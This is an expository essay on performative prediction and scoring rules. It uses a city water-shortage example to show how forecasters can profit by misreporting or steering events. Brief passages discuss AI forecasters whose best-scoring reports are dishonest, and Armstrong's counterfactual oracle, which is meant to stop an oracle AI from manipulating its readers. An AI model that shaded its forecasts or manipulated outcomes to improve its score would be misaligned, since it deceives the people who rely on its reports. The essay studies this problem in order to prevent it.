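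Outside influences on the event can also help. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study data that depend only partly on the model, with a share α coming from causes it can't affect. The ratio then falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. Suppose household hoarding determines whether there is a shortage in only 40% of years, and the weather determines it in the rest, with an even chance of a shortage. The steepest slope falls from 2 to 0.8, so 0.5 is the only correct forecast left, and refitting reaches it from any starting point. But the outside causes may change over time, and the correct forecast with them. Lee and Zrnic bound the total extra loss from refitting by a multiple of the starting error plus the total distance the solution moves. A forecaster can keep up with a slowly warming climate by refitting, but if conditions vary widely from year to year, her forecast will always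 be fitted to the previous year's conditions.

All this assumes that the forecaster sees the true rate after each forecast. With one observation a year and a true chance of 0.4, it would take 96 years to estimate the rate with a standard error of 0.05. A city can't wait that long for new data each time it refits, so it also has a practical reason to use all its past data.

### Stability and optimality

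Perdomo and his co-authors defined two standards for a model whose use changes the data. Let θ stand for the model, z for an observation, D(θ) for the distribution of observations when the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss. A model θ* is performatively stable if, for every rival θ,

average of ℓ(z; θ*) over D(θ*) ≤ average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ*).

It is performatively optimal if, for every rival θ,

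average of ℓ(z; θ*) over D(θ*) ≤ average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ).

Stability and optimality differ only in the data used to evaluate each rival model. Stability uses the data that θ* produced, whereas optimality uses the data the rival would have produced itself. A forecaster who refits has no reason to change a stable model, because no other model better fits the data that model produces. When the forecast is a single probability scored by squared loss, the stable forecasts are the correct ones.

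The distinction between stable and optimal models is similar to one in game theory, as Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side does its best given what the other is doing now. An optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side moves first and takes into account how the other will respond.

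With the water-saving households, the stable forecast is 0.4 and has an expected squared loss of 0.24. The optimal forecast is 0.425, with a loss of 0.23875. At 0.425 the true chance is 0.3875, so the forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes shortages rarer and therefore easier to predict. The gain is tiny here, but it gives a forecaster paid by squared loss a reason to exaggerate.

In other cases the gap is large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a problem can have only one stable model and that this model can have the highest loss of all. In a version of the water example, suppose households hoard in proportion to the forecast f, so that the chance of a shortage is 0.125 + 0.75f. The only correct forecast is 0.5, which has an expected squared loss of 0.25. Forecasts of 0 and 1 each have an expected loss of only 0.125, the first because it calms people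 and makes shortages rare, and the second because nearly everyone panics and the shortage usually comes. Every other forecast also has a lower expected loss than the correct one. Yet because the slope of 0.75 is less than 1, repeated refitting will lead the forecaster to 0.5 wherever she starts.

Perdomo and his co-authors showed that there is a limit to how far apart stable and optimal models can be, but in this example the limit is 1.5, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas make sense anywhere else.

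They also show that standard methods can find an optimal model if εβ/γ is below 1/2 and mixing two models produces data no worse than a mixture of the data from each. Under these conditions, the loss has a single minimum. A probability that reacts to the forecast in a straight line always meets the second condition, so a slope below 1/2 is enough. With an upward slope between 1/2 and 1, refitting still converges, but it can converge to the worst forecast, as when the chance of a shortage is 0.125 + 0.75f. For some straight-line reactions, such as when a predicted landslide keeps voters at home, the loss can have a single minimum however strong the reaction is.

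In these easier cases, Miller and colleagues suggest first estimating the reaction, then choosing the model that would do best given that estimate. Refitting skips the estimate, so it can reach an optimal model only by coincidence.

### Finding a single stable model

A stable model can exist and still be hard to compute. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems for which a solution always exists but nobody knows an efficient general way to find one. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium in a game where the players' interests are not directly opposed. An efficient method for finding stable models would also solve that problem efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The result holds even for squared loss and a reaction that follows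 a straight-line formula.

Adding a penalty to the loss can increase γ until the ratio falls below 1, but they warn that this can also eliminate the solutions worth finding. They also show that any method that learns about the problem only by refitting, however clever, will sometimes need exponentially many refits.

The difficulty comes from having many parameters that affect each other, so it doesn't arise for a city that issues one probability. If the reaction is continuous, the forecaster can try 0.5, see whether shortages are more or less common than that, and move to the middle of the half that must contain a correct forecast. With the water-saving households, 0.5 leads to a shortage rate of 0.35, so she tries 0.25, which leads to 0.475, so she tries 0.375. Seven trials narrow the range to less than 0.01. The difficulty matters for a model that forecasts demand in a thousand districts,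 where people in each district respond to the forecasts for the others.

### Mixing forecasts

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems, non-existence and intractability, by letting the forecaster choose at random from a mixture of models. The public reacts to the forecast she issues, not to the mixture. A mixture is stable if no single forecast has a lower average loss on the events that the mixture produces.

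They prove that any learner with low external regret produces such a mixture. Suppose a learner issues forecasts f₁, …, f_T over T rounds with external regret at most Reg, and the mixture picks one of them at random. On average, the expected loss of this mixture exceeds that of any fixed forecast, judged on the same events, by at most Reg/T.

Over T rounds, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any rival forecast g by at most Reg. As the earlier proof of the regret bound showed, this can hold whatever caused the events, including the learner's own forecasts. These losses depend partly on luck because they are measured on the events that happened. But the learner uses no randomness, so past events determine its forecast before the new event occurs. Given that forecast, the event is a fair draw from the probability that the forecast produced. Luck therefore averages out, and the same bound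 applies to expected losses. It also applies to the mixture, which contains the same forecasts in the same proportions.

The theorem places no condition on the reaction function, which can have any number of jumps. The theorem requires only that losses are bounded and that the learner's regret guarantee holds when events depend on its current forecast. Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to several forecasters that influence the same events, such as rival navigation apps that affect each other's traffic, and to events that depend on the whole history of forecasts.

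Low external regret leads to stability because both are defined by scoring rivals on the events that the learner's own forecasts produced. Optimality is closer to policy regret.

One qualifying learner simply forecasts, each year, the share of all past years that had a shortage. For squared loss, its external regret after T years is at most 1 + ln T, so after 100 years no fixed forecast can beat the mixture by more than about 0.056 a year on average.

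Farina and Perdomo illustrate the theorem with an example from the 2020 paper, in which the event happens if the forecast is at most 1/2 and does not happen otherwise. No forecast is stable, and refitting to the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. If the event happens the first time, refitting to all past outcomes gives forecasts of 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which approach 1/2. The average loss approaches 1/4, the lowest that any forecast can achieve in this example, so the stable mixture is also optimal.

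### What a stable mixture costs the city

For the city that restricts water use when the forecast is above 1/3, a forecast equal to the share of past years with a shortage hovers around 1/3, as the average of A and B did. For shortages to keep coming in a third of years, the city must restrict in 8 years out of 15, since 8/15 × 0.1 + 7/15 × 0.6 = 1/3. (With the average, it restricted in only half the years, because that method only had to keep the two records level.) No fixed forecast does better on these events than this mixture of forecasts above and below 1/3. Yet the chance of a shortage is 0.1 in years with restrictions and 0.6 in the others, so every forecast in the mixture is wrong for the year it is given.

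| Forecasts issued | Years with restriction | Expected squared loss | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always just above 1/3 | All | 0.14 | 2.40 |
| Stable mixture around 1/3 | 8 in 15 | 0.22 | 4.08 |
| Always 0.6, as A does | All | 0.34 | 2.40 |
| Alternating between 0.6 and 0.1 | Half | 0.42 | 4.20 |
| Always 0.1, as B does | None | 0.49 | 6.00 |

The stable mixture costs the city 4.08 a year, while restricting every year costs 2.4. The city would therefore save 1.68 a year by listening to A, even though A is much less accurate.

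A forecaster who always says slightly more than 1/3 has the lowest squared loss. Her forecasts also lead the city to restrict every year, which gives the lowest cost in the table. But when the city restricts, the true chance is 0.1, less than a third of what she announces. Anyone who refitted her forecast to the record would lower it to 0.1, and the city would stop restricting.

It is also a coincidence that the forecast with the lowest squared loss has the lowest cost here. When households hoard in proportion to the forecast, forecasts of 0 and 1 tie for the lowest squared loss. A forecast of 0 leads to shortages in an eighth of years and a forecast of 1 in seven-eighths, but a forecaster who only minimizes squared loss has no reason to prefer 0.

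## Scoring forecasters who can influence the event

A city might pay its forecasters by their scores to give them a reason to be accurate. This works if forecasts can't affect whether there is a water shortage. If they can, the forecast that pays best may be wrong. In the example of the water-saving households, a forecast of 0.425 scores slightly better than the correct forecast of 0.4.

A payment rule is a proper scoring rule if a forecaster who cannot affect the event maximizes her expected score by reporting the probability she believes. It is strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected score. Paying 1 minus the squared loss is strictly proper, but the proof assumes that the probability of the event is the same whatever she reports, which may be false if she can influence the event.

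### Where the proof assumes no influence

Suppose the forecaster thinks the chance of a shortage is p, and reports f. Her expected squared loss is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the squared error of her report. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, peaking at 0.25 when p is 1/2 and falling to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If her report cannot change p, the second term is the same whatever she reports, so she can only reduce the first, which she does by reporting p.

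That last step assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote his condition that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her can influence the event.

If the forecast does affect the event, the reaction function R(f) replaces p:

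expected loss = (f − R(f))² + R(f)(1 − R(f)).

The forecaster can now lower her loss either by being accurate or by making the event easier to predict. Close to a correct forecast, small errors add almost nothing to the first term, which squares them. The second term changes much faster, by about 0.01 × (1 − 2f) times the slope of R when she moves her report by 0.01. So if the correct forecast is between 0 and 1, she can gain by departing from it unless it is exactly 1/2 or the slope of R is zero there. She will move her report in whichever direction pushes the chance of a shortage away from 1/2.

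### Forecasts that pull the event towards them

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a self-fulfilling reaction as

R(f) = αf + (1 − α)p,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the forecast pulls the event towards it. One of his examples is a forecast of high inflation, which leads people to buy before prices rise and so causes inflation. The correct forecast is p, because announcing p leaves the chance at p.

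If α is below 1/2, the report with the lowest expected squared loss is

p − α(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − 2α)),

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. If α is above 1/2, the loss is lowest at 0 or 1, and the forecaster only has to compare the two.

Suppose households hoard water when they hear a worrying forecast, and the correct forecast is 0.4. Its expected loss is 0.24 for every α.

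| Pull of the forecast (α) | Best-scoring report | Chance of a shortage after it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.160 |

When the forecaster's influence is 0.6, she does best by forecasting no risk of a shortage, although shortages will still come in 16% of years. The city may not mind, because the correct forecast would have led to shortages in 40% of years. But if the correct forecast were 60%, she would do best by saying that a shortage was certain, which would raise the chance to 84%.

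Chan also considers reactions that pull extreme forecasts back towards 1/2, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. The distortion is then reversed, and forecasters overstate small probabilities. A city that doesn't know how people react therefore can't simply adjust the forecasts it receives.

Chan's model also allows for audits. The further the report is from p, the more likely the forecaster is to pay a fine. Higher fines move her report closer to p, but no fine makes it equal p, because the expected fine also barely changes near an honest report. When α is 0.4, the expected fine would have to be 3.8 times the squared distance from p to bring her report within 0.01 of 0.4.

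Chan therefore suggests paying a fixed salary and relying on audits alone. This only works if the auditor knows what the forecaster should have said. An auditor might find a human forecaster's private estimate in her files, but Chan admits that it is unclear how anyone could penalize an algorithm for misreporting.

### How large the error can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask how wrong a human or AI forecaster's best-scoring report can be, and whether a different scoring rule would help. They prove that under any strictly proper rule, the best-scoring report can be incorrect even when there is only one correct forecast. If the function relating the report to the event's probability is smooth and drawn at random, then under mild conditions the probability that the best-scoring report is a correct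 forecast between 0 and 1 is zero.

For a single probability, a short calculation gives the size of the error. Let G(f) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports f when the true probability is f. For any strictly proper rule, G is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. When the event reacts to the forecast, her expected score is

G(f) + G′(f)(R(f) − f),

where G′ is the slope of G. At the best report, this expression has a slope of zero, so

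f − R(f) = R′(f) · G′(f)/G″(f).

The error is the slope of the reaction multiplied by a ratio that depends only on the scoring rule. For squared loss, the ratio is f − 1/2. In the drift example with α = 0.4, the best report is 0.2, which is 0.3 away from 1/2, so the error is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

Under squared loss, the error is at most L/2, where L is the steepest slope of the reaction. If L is below 1, the report is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the correct forecast.

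With only two outcomes, the city can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a rule for which the ratio G′(f)/G″(f) is small everywhere. If G′(f) is e^(Kf), the ratio is 1/K, so setting K to 50 keeps the error within 0.01 for reactions with slopes up to 0.5.

The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. With K at 50, a small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score over 4,000 times as much when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Nobody would pay a forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. An AI model trained on such a rule might predict poorly wherever the stakes were low.

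The exponential rule also makes the forecaster prefer some correct forecasts to others. When the households' hoarding makes 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all correct, she earns most by announcing 0.9, and the city then has a shortage in nine years out of ten. The city could reverse the rule so that lower correct forecasts earn more, and she would then announce 0.1.

No such rule exists for three or more outcomes. Suppose the city wants separate probabilities for a severe shortage, a mild one and none. With any proper rule, some reactions will leave an error above a certain size. When reactions are weak, that size is roughly proportional to their strength, so the city can reduce the error by weakening the reaction.

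Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with squared loss, using two outcomes and making the event's chance a linear function of the forecast. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit. For example, if the slope is 0.4 and the correct forecast is 1/3, the best-scoring report is 0, which makes the actual chance 0.2. For steeper slopes, the worst error fell because the event's chance followed the forecast more closely.

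The test with five outcomes used 1,000 random reactions, minus 52 that took more than two minutes to solve. Each error was the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities. The average error was 0.100, the median was 0.076, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. An error of 0.1 could mean that two of the five probabilities were each wrong by 0.07. The average distance from the correct forecast was 0.152. The strength of the reaction was only weakly related to the error (correlation 0.31), and the position of the correct forecast mattered more.

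Large errors therefore don't require a specially constructed example. But the reactions were randomly generated rather than based on measurements of how people respond, so we can't infer how large the errors would be for real forecasters.

### Accurate beliefs and supported beliefs

Calling the best-scoring forecast dishonest may seem odd, since a forecaster with a low loss has, on average, come closer to what happened. Philosophers face the same question about beliefs. In 2013 Hilary Greaves published a set of cases in which a person's confidence affects what is true, and asked what that person ought to believe.

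In one case, the more confident Alice is that she will be promoted, the less likely her insecure boss is to promote her. If her confidence is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Only a confidence of 1/2 matches the chance it produces, and it also has the lowest expected squared loss. In another case, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence, so any level of confidence is correct. The most accurate beliefs are certainty that he will make it and certainty that he will fall, and Bob has a practical reason to prefer the first.

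Accuracy and evidence conflict in a third case. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. More children, who can read her mind, are waiting in a summerhouse. If she is certain that the child she sees is there, each of the others has a 1/2 chance of coming out. The less confident she is, the likelier they are to come out, and if she is certain that no child is there, they all will.

Suppose ten children are waiting. If Emily believes what she sees, her best credence about each of them is 1/2, so her total expected squared loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that nobody is in front of her, her loss is 1 for that belief and 0 for her beliefs about the ten children, for a total of 1. So she can make her beliefs more accurate overall by believing something she can plainly see is false.

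Someone who cares only about accuracy might accept this, since Emily gives up one true belief and gains certainty about ten other things. Most people think she should believe what she sees. Greaves found that causal decision theory, applied to beliefs, handled most of her cases well, but that none of the theories she examined gave the intuitive answer in cases like Emily's.

The intuitive answer seems right, at least for forecasters. A belief is supposed to fit the world. If holding it changes the world so that other beliefs fit better, that is no reason to think it true. A city that asks whether its reservoir is low wants to know whether it is. But if the city adds a forecaster's score for the reservoir to her scores for ten districts, she may gain by misreporting the reservoir to make the districts more predictable. The drift example shows that a forecaster can have the same incentive even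 when she is scored on a single question.

### Forecasters who want a particular decision

Some forecasters care about more than their scores. Herrmann considers two kinds of malicious expert. The first, perhaps working for a hostile government, wants the chooser to predict badly. Herrmann reports work by Truong and co-authors (2017) on how such an expert can best mislead a learner that uses a weighted average of forecasts. If the learner uses logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the expert should lie in every round. With absolute loss, in a restricted setting, she should be honest until she has enough weight and lie from then on. Both strategies require her to know the outcome and the other experts' forecasts in advance, which Herrmann reasonably considers implausible.

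The second kind of expert wants a particular policy. Herrmann argues that manipulation will hurt this expert, because she needs a good record before anyone will listen, and each deliberately bad forecast lowers her weight.

This argument is good when the forecast doesn't affect the event, but it can fail for the city that restricts water use when the forecast is above 1/3. Suppose a forecaster who sells water tanks wants restrictions every year. She can get them, along with the best available record, by always forecasting just above 1/3. A forecaster who wants no restrictions has to accept a worse score, with an expected loss of at least 0.31, compared with 0.14 for the tank seller.

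Another approach is to cancel the forecaster's interest in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who must hold a ceremony either in the park or in a private banquet hall. The mayor asks a weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, for the probability of rain. Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast is above 0.5, and pays the forecaster 1 minus her squared loss. She also gets a kickback worth 0.2 if the mayor books the hall.

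If the forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 0.4, an honest report gives her an expected score of 0.76. A report just above 0.5 gives her 0.75 for the forecast plus the 0.2. She would exaggerate whenever she thought the chance was between about 0.05 and 0.5.

Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, under which the mayor deducts 0.2 from the fee whenever she books the hall. The forecaster's total is then 1 minus the squared loss for either venue, so the forecaster has no reason to lie. Boutilier proves that honesty is optimal under exactly those rules that combine a proper score with a deduction equal to the forecaster's benefit from the decision. The mayor has to reveal which venue she chose, but she doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance.

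The mayor has to know the size of the kickback. If her estimate is wrong by up to 0.01, the forecaster may shift the forecast by up to 0.1. The damage is limited, because small shifts change the decision only when the forecast is near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the venues.

The forecaster may also refuse to take part and hope that the mayor books the hall anyway. To prevent this, the mayor must offer her at least as much as she would expect to gain from her favourite decision. This can be expensive, so the method works best with forecasters who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the mayor's.

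Boutilier's rule assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event. This holds for the choice of venue, which doesn't affect the rain, but not for restricting water use, which affects shortages. Even a forecaster with no outside interests then cares whether the city restricts water use, because shortages are easier to predict when it does. The unpredictability term is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 with restriction and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 without.

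### Passing a calibration test

Instead of scoring its forecaster, the city might check whether she is calibrated. She is calibrated if shortages occurred in about 60% of the years for which she forecast 60%, and likewise for her other forecasts. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that a forecaster can pass this test and still steer the chooser.

For example, suppose that restriction makes shortages less harmful but no longer less likely. The chance of a shortage is 0.6 after a dry winter and 0.1 after a wet one, and half of all winters are dry. If the forecaster is honest, the city restricts in half the years, at an average cost of 2.7. The tank seller instead forecasts 0.35 every year. She is perfectly calibrated, because shortages occur in 35% of years, but her forecasts lead the city to restrict every year, at an average cost of 3.4.

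External regret would not reveal the problem, because the city pays exactly what it would have paid if it had always imposed restrictions, and less than the 3.5 it would have paid without them. Jain and Perchet prove more generally that a chooser who follows calibrated forecasts has no external regret in the long run. Squared loss distinguishes the two forecasters, because the tank seller's expected loss is 0.23 and the honest forecaster's is 0.165.

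Their main theorem shows that, for events that follow a stable random pattern, a forecaster can merge high and low honest forecasts and still pass the test in the long run, as long as each number she announces equals the average of the chances behind it. This lets her make her forecasts vaguer than the truth, but not more extreme. The theorem assumes that the penalty for failing the test is large enough to deter her.

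In one example, a financial platform gains when users spend longer looking for information. The true chance that the market will be good is either 5% or 95%, but the platform announces 15% or 85%. When the true chance is 5%, it announces 15% eight times out of nine and 85% otherwise, and it does the reverse when the true chance is 95%. The market is then good on 15% of the days with a 15% forecast.

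In Jain and Perchet's model, the forecasts don't influence the events. When forecasts do influence events, calibration can be an even weaker test. Suppose people hoard in response to a shortage forecast, so that either 0.1 or 0.9 would be correct if announced. A forecaster who wants shortages can then announce 0.9 every year and pass the test.

### Forecasters who can act on the event

A forecaster may also be able to change the event directly after reporting. Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied such forecasters in 2009. Suppose the city's forecaster works at the waterworks. If she has reported f and the chance of a shortage is q, her expected squared loss is

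f² + (1 − 2f)q.

If f, the forecaster's reported probability of a shortage, is above 1/2, she can lower her expected squared loss by making a shortage more likely. After reporting 0.6, she could lower it from 0.24 to 0.16 by opening a valve and making the shortage certain. If she planned ahead, she could reduce her loss to zero by reporting 1 and causing a shortage or by reporting 0 and preventing one, so squared loss gives her no reason to prefer prevention.

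One fix is to add 1 to the forecaster's loss whenever there is a shortage, whatever she forecast. Her expected loss then multiplies q, the probability of a shortage, by 2 − 2f, where f is her forecast. This multiplier is never negative, so she can't gain by causing a shortage. If she has no influence on the event, an honest forecast still minimizes her expected loss, because the added loss doesn't depend on her forecast.

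However, she now pays for droughts that she could not have prevented, so the city may have to offer a higher fee. The charge can also make her public forecasts worse. With the water-saving households, her best-scoring report rises from 0.425 to 0.55 while the actual chance of a shortage falls to 0.325, because paying for every shortage gives her a reason to frighten people into saving water.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody read

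The proof that squared loss is proper holds again if the city scores only forecasts that could not have influenced anyone. The forecaster seals her report, and a lottery then decides whether the city opens it before the event. The city scores her only if the report stayed sealed until then. Stuart Armstrong proposed this arrangement for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, and called an oracle scored this way a counterfactual oracle.

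Let w be the probability that the report stays sealed, and p₀ the chance of a shortage in that case. The forecaster's expected loss is

w × [(f − p₀)² + p₀(1 − p₀)].

The forecaster's report cannot affect p₀, so she does best by reporting p₀ honestly. She also gains nothing by manipulating readers, because she is not scored in years when anyone reads her forecast.

The drawback is that her forecast is for a year in which nobody hears from her. In the example of the water-saving households, she reports 0.6, which is wrong once the city publishes it.

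Whether the answer helps the city depends on what the city does without a forecast. If it normally leaves water use unrestricted, p₀ is 0.6. After reading this, the city restricts water use, which is the better policy. If it normally restricts water use, p₀ is 0.1, and the city may stop restricting it, as it did when it trusted B.

Sealing a report also raises the city's expected loss for that year from 2.4 to 6, if the city leaves water use unrestricted whenever it has no forecast. On average, sealing one report in ten would add 0.36 a year to the loss and provide only one score per decade. The method is more practical for questions that arise many times a day. In either case, the forecaster must have no control over the lottery and no other way to make her forecast known.

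### Scoring only the gap

Boeken and colleagues propose keeping the forecasts public and removing the unpredictability term from the score. This would leave only the squared gap between the forecast and the resulting probability, (f − R(f))², which they call the performative divergence. It is zero for a correct forecast and positive for any other.

The city cannot observe R(f), but it can estimate the gap if it sees at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast. If shortages occur in a share m of n such cases, the estimate is

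(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in m, so the estimate is right on average for any n of at least 2. With two cases, the estimate equals the product of the two errors, (f − y₁)(f − y₂), where each y is 1 for a shortage and 0 otherwise. Because the cases are independent, the expected product is the squared gap, (f − R(f))².

With the water-saving households, the correct forecast of 0.4 now has an expected charge of zero, and the exaggerated forecast of 0.425 has an expected charge of 0.0014. When the chance of a shortage is 0.125 + 0.75f, the correct forecast of 0.5 has the highest expected squared loss, but it is the only forecast with no gap between it and the resulting chance of a shortage.

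The incentive is weak if the city has few cases. With two cases, the forecaster's charge at 0.4 has a standard deviation of 0.24, more than 150 times the expected charge for exaggerating. Boeken and colleagues point out that the average is still right, but a forecaster might reasonably ignore such a small difference. The city must also keep each forecast in place for two years, or use the same one for two districts that react the same way.

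The method also does not help the city choose among correct forecasts. Where 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are all correct, each has an expected charge of zero, so a forecaster who wants shortages is free to announce 0.9. The guarantee applies only if a correct forecast exists. No forecast is correct for the city that restricts above 1/3, and no way of scoring a single probability can change that.

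## Forecasts for each possible act

If no single probability would be a correct forecast, a city can ask for two, one for each act. The forecaster says the chance of a shortage is 0.1 if the city restricts and 0.6 if it does not. The city restricts and has a shortage in one year out of ten, as she forecast.

Herrmann suggests asking every expert for a forecast conditional on each possible act. Climate scientists already make forecasts like this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a range of future temperatures for each of several pollution scenarios, without predicting which scenario governments will choose. Herrmann leaves open how to weight the experts afterwards, since the chooser never sees what would have happened under the acts she did not take. He wonders whether methods for learning when some outcomes are unobserved could solve this problem.

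### When the act carries all the influence

According to Boeken and colleagues, a conditional forecast solves the problem only if the forecast influences the event solely through the act and nothing else influences both the act and the event. The chance of a shortage under each act is then the same whatever the forecaster says, so she has a fixed target. Boeken and colleagues also prove that if the forecast influences the act and either condition might fail, there is always some possible reaction for which no conditional forecast is correct.

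The first condition fails if households read the forecast in the newspaper. Suppose a figure of 0.15 or less for restricted years reassures them, so they save less water and the chance of a shortage in those years becomes 0.2. A higher figure worries them, and the chance stays at 0.1. No forecast for restricted years is then correct. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a separate probability for each combination of actions by the city and the households. If each has two options, that makes four probabilities, and only one of the four combinations will occur in any year.

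Describing the acts vaguely causes a similar problem. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) describes a professor who asks how much he would enjoy each nearby restaurant, without saying what he would order. A forecast that he will dislike one restaurant may lead him to order something cheap there, which makes the forecast come true. "Restrict water use" could mean a ban on garden hoses or strict rationing, and the forecast may affect which one the city chooses.

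The second condition fails if dry winters make both restrictions and shortages more likely. Records of past restrictions can then be badly misleading, even if the forecaster is honest. She may not be, because the city can check only one of her two forecasts each year.

### Talking the chooser out of the better act

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published an example in which a forecaster gains by lying about an act that the chooser then never tries. One act has a 0.5 chance of success and the other 0.25. The chooser takes whichever act has the higher forecast. Suppose she pays the forecaster minus the squared loss on that act, as in the version Boeken and colleagues give.

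If the forecaster is honest, the chooser takes the first act and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster says 0.2 for the first act and 0.25 for the second, the chooser takes the second. The forecast for that act is correct, and the expected score rises to about −0.19 because the second act is easier to predict. The chooser's chance of success falls by half, from 0.5 to 0.25, and her records will not show that the 0.2 was false.

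In the water example, the forecaster has no such incentive, because the better act, restricting, also happens to have the more predictable outcome, with an expected squared loss of 0.09 against 0.24. In a drier climate, the chance of a shortage might rise to 0.4 with restriction and 0.9 without it. Restricting would still be much better for the city, at an expected cost of 3.6 against 9, but its outcome would now be harder to predict.

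The forecaster's best report in this case is false for both acts. She says that a shortage is certain if the city restricts and gives a probability just under 0.6 if it does not. The city calculates a cost of 6 for restricting and slightly less for not restricting, so it does not restrict. She has to understate the chance of a shortage without restrictions, or the city would restrict. Even so, her expected loss is about 0.18, compared with 0.24 if she had been honest.

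Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can solve the problem if the chooser always takes the act that looks best. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, as squared loss does. The reason is easy to see for a strictly proper rule that scores only the forecast for the act taken. Symmetry gives honest forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 the same expected score. Strict propriety makes the expected score of an honest forecast curve upwards as a function of the probability, so it is lowest at 0.5. A chooser who wants success therefore prefers a chance of 0.5 to one of 0.25, but a forecaster scored by such a rule prefers the act with the 0.25 chance.

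Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result for ordinary scoring rules. Under mild assumptions, some ways of choosing acts make the best-scoring forecast wrong even about the act taken. This can happen even if the forecast does not affect the chance of the event under any act, as in the drier city.

### Frequencies and effects

Now suppose the forecaster is honest and takes her two probabilities from the city's records. Half of all winters are dry. The city's engineers measure the snow, and the city usually restricts water use after a dry winter.

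| Winter | Chance of a shortage with restriction | Chance without restriction | How often the city restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.3 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Wet | 0.05 | 0.2 | 10% |

A dry winter precedes 90% of the years with restriction, so shortages occur in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 27.5% of them. A wet winter precedes 90% of the years without restriction, so shortages occur in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27% of them. As in the upstream city's records, restriction appears to have no effect. But if the city restricted every year, shortages would occur in 17.5% of years, and if it never did, they would occur in 55%.

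Statisticians call the dry winter a confounder because it influences both the act and the event. If the forecaster reports 0.275 and 0.27, she describes the records correctly, but the city then calculates expected costs of 3.1 for restricting and 2.7 for not restricting, so it stops restricting. Its average yearly cost rises from 2.9 to 5.5.

Her forecast also stops being true once the city no longer restricts after dry winters, because shortages then occur in 55% of unrestricted years instead of 27%. The frequency of shortages under each act depends on when the city tends to take that act, and the forecast can change when it does so. Boeken and colleagues therefore have to rule out confounders.

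If the forecaster knows which winters were dry, she can work out the shortage rate for each kind of winter. Averaging the two rates gives 17.5% with restriction and 55% without, since half the winters are dry. Giving the city separate forecasts for dry and wet winters would be better still, because the city would then restrict only after dry winters, at an average cost of 2.6 a year, against 2.7 for restricting every year.

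A century of records would include only about five unrestricted years after dry winters, so her estimate for those years would be rough. The method also requires a record of the reason for each decision. If officials restricted water use based on unrecorded hunches that were often right, the forecaster can't make the correction.

### Decision markets and futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations could get conditional forecasts from decision markets. A decision market is a set of prediction markets, one for each possible act. In each one, traders bet on what will happen if the organisation takes that act. The organisation then takes the act with the best forecast, settles the bets on it, and cancels the other bets.

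*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that traders in such a market can profit by lying. In one example, a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to the market's forecasts. Those forecasts are currently 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance. The market pays her for improving on the previous forecast.

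If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar market, so she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she earns an expected 2/9, on Chen and colleagues' scale, for correcting the solar forecast. By her own estimate, this reduces the company's chance of a profit from 2/5 to 1/3.

Hanson also proposed futarchy, a form of government in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and decision markets would determine policy. The government would adopt a policy if traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it. Critics object that the market prices show how high traders expect welfare to be *when* a government adopts a policy, which may differ from the policy's effect on welfare.

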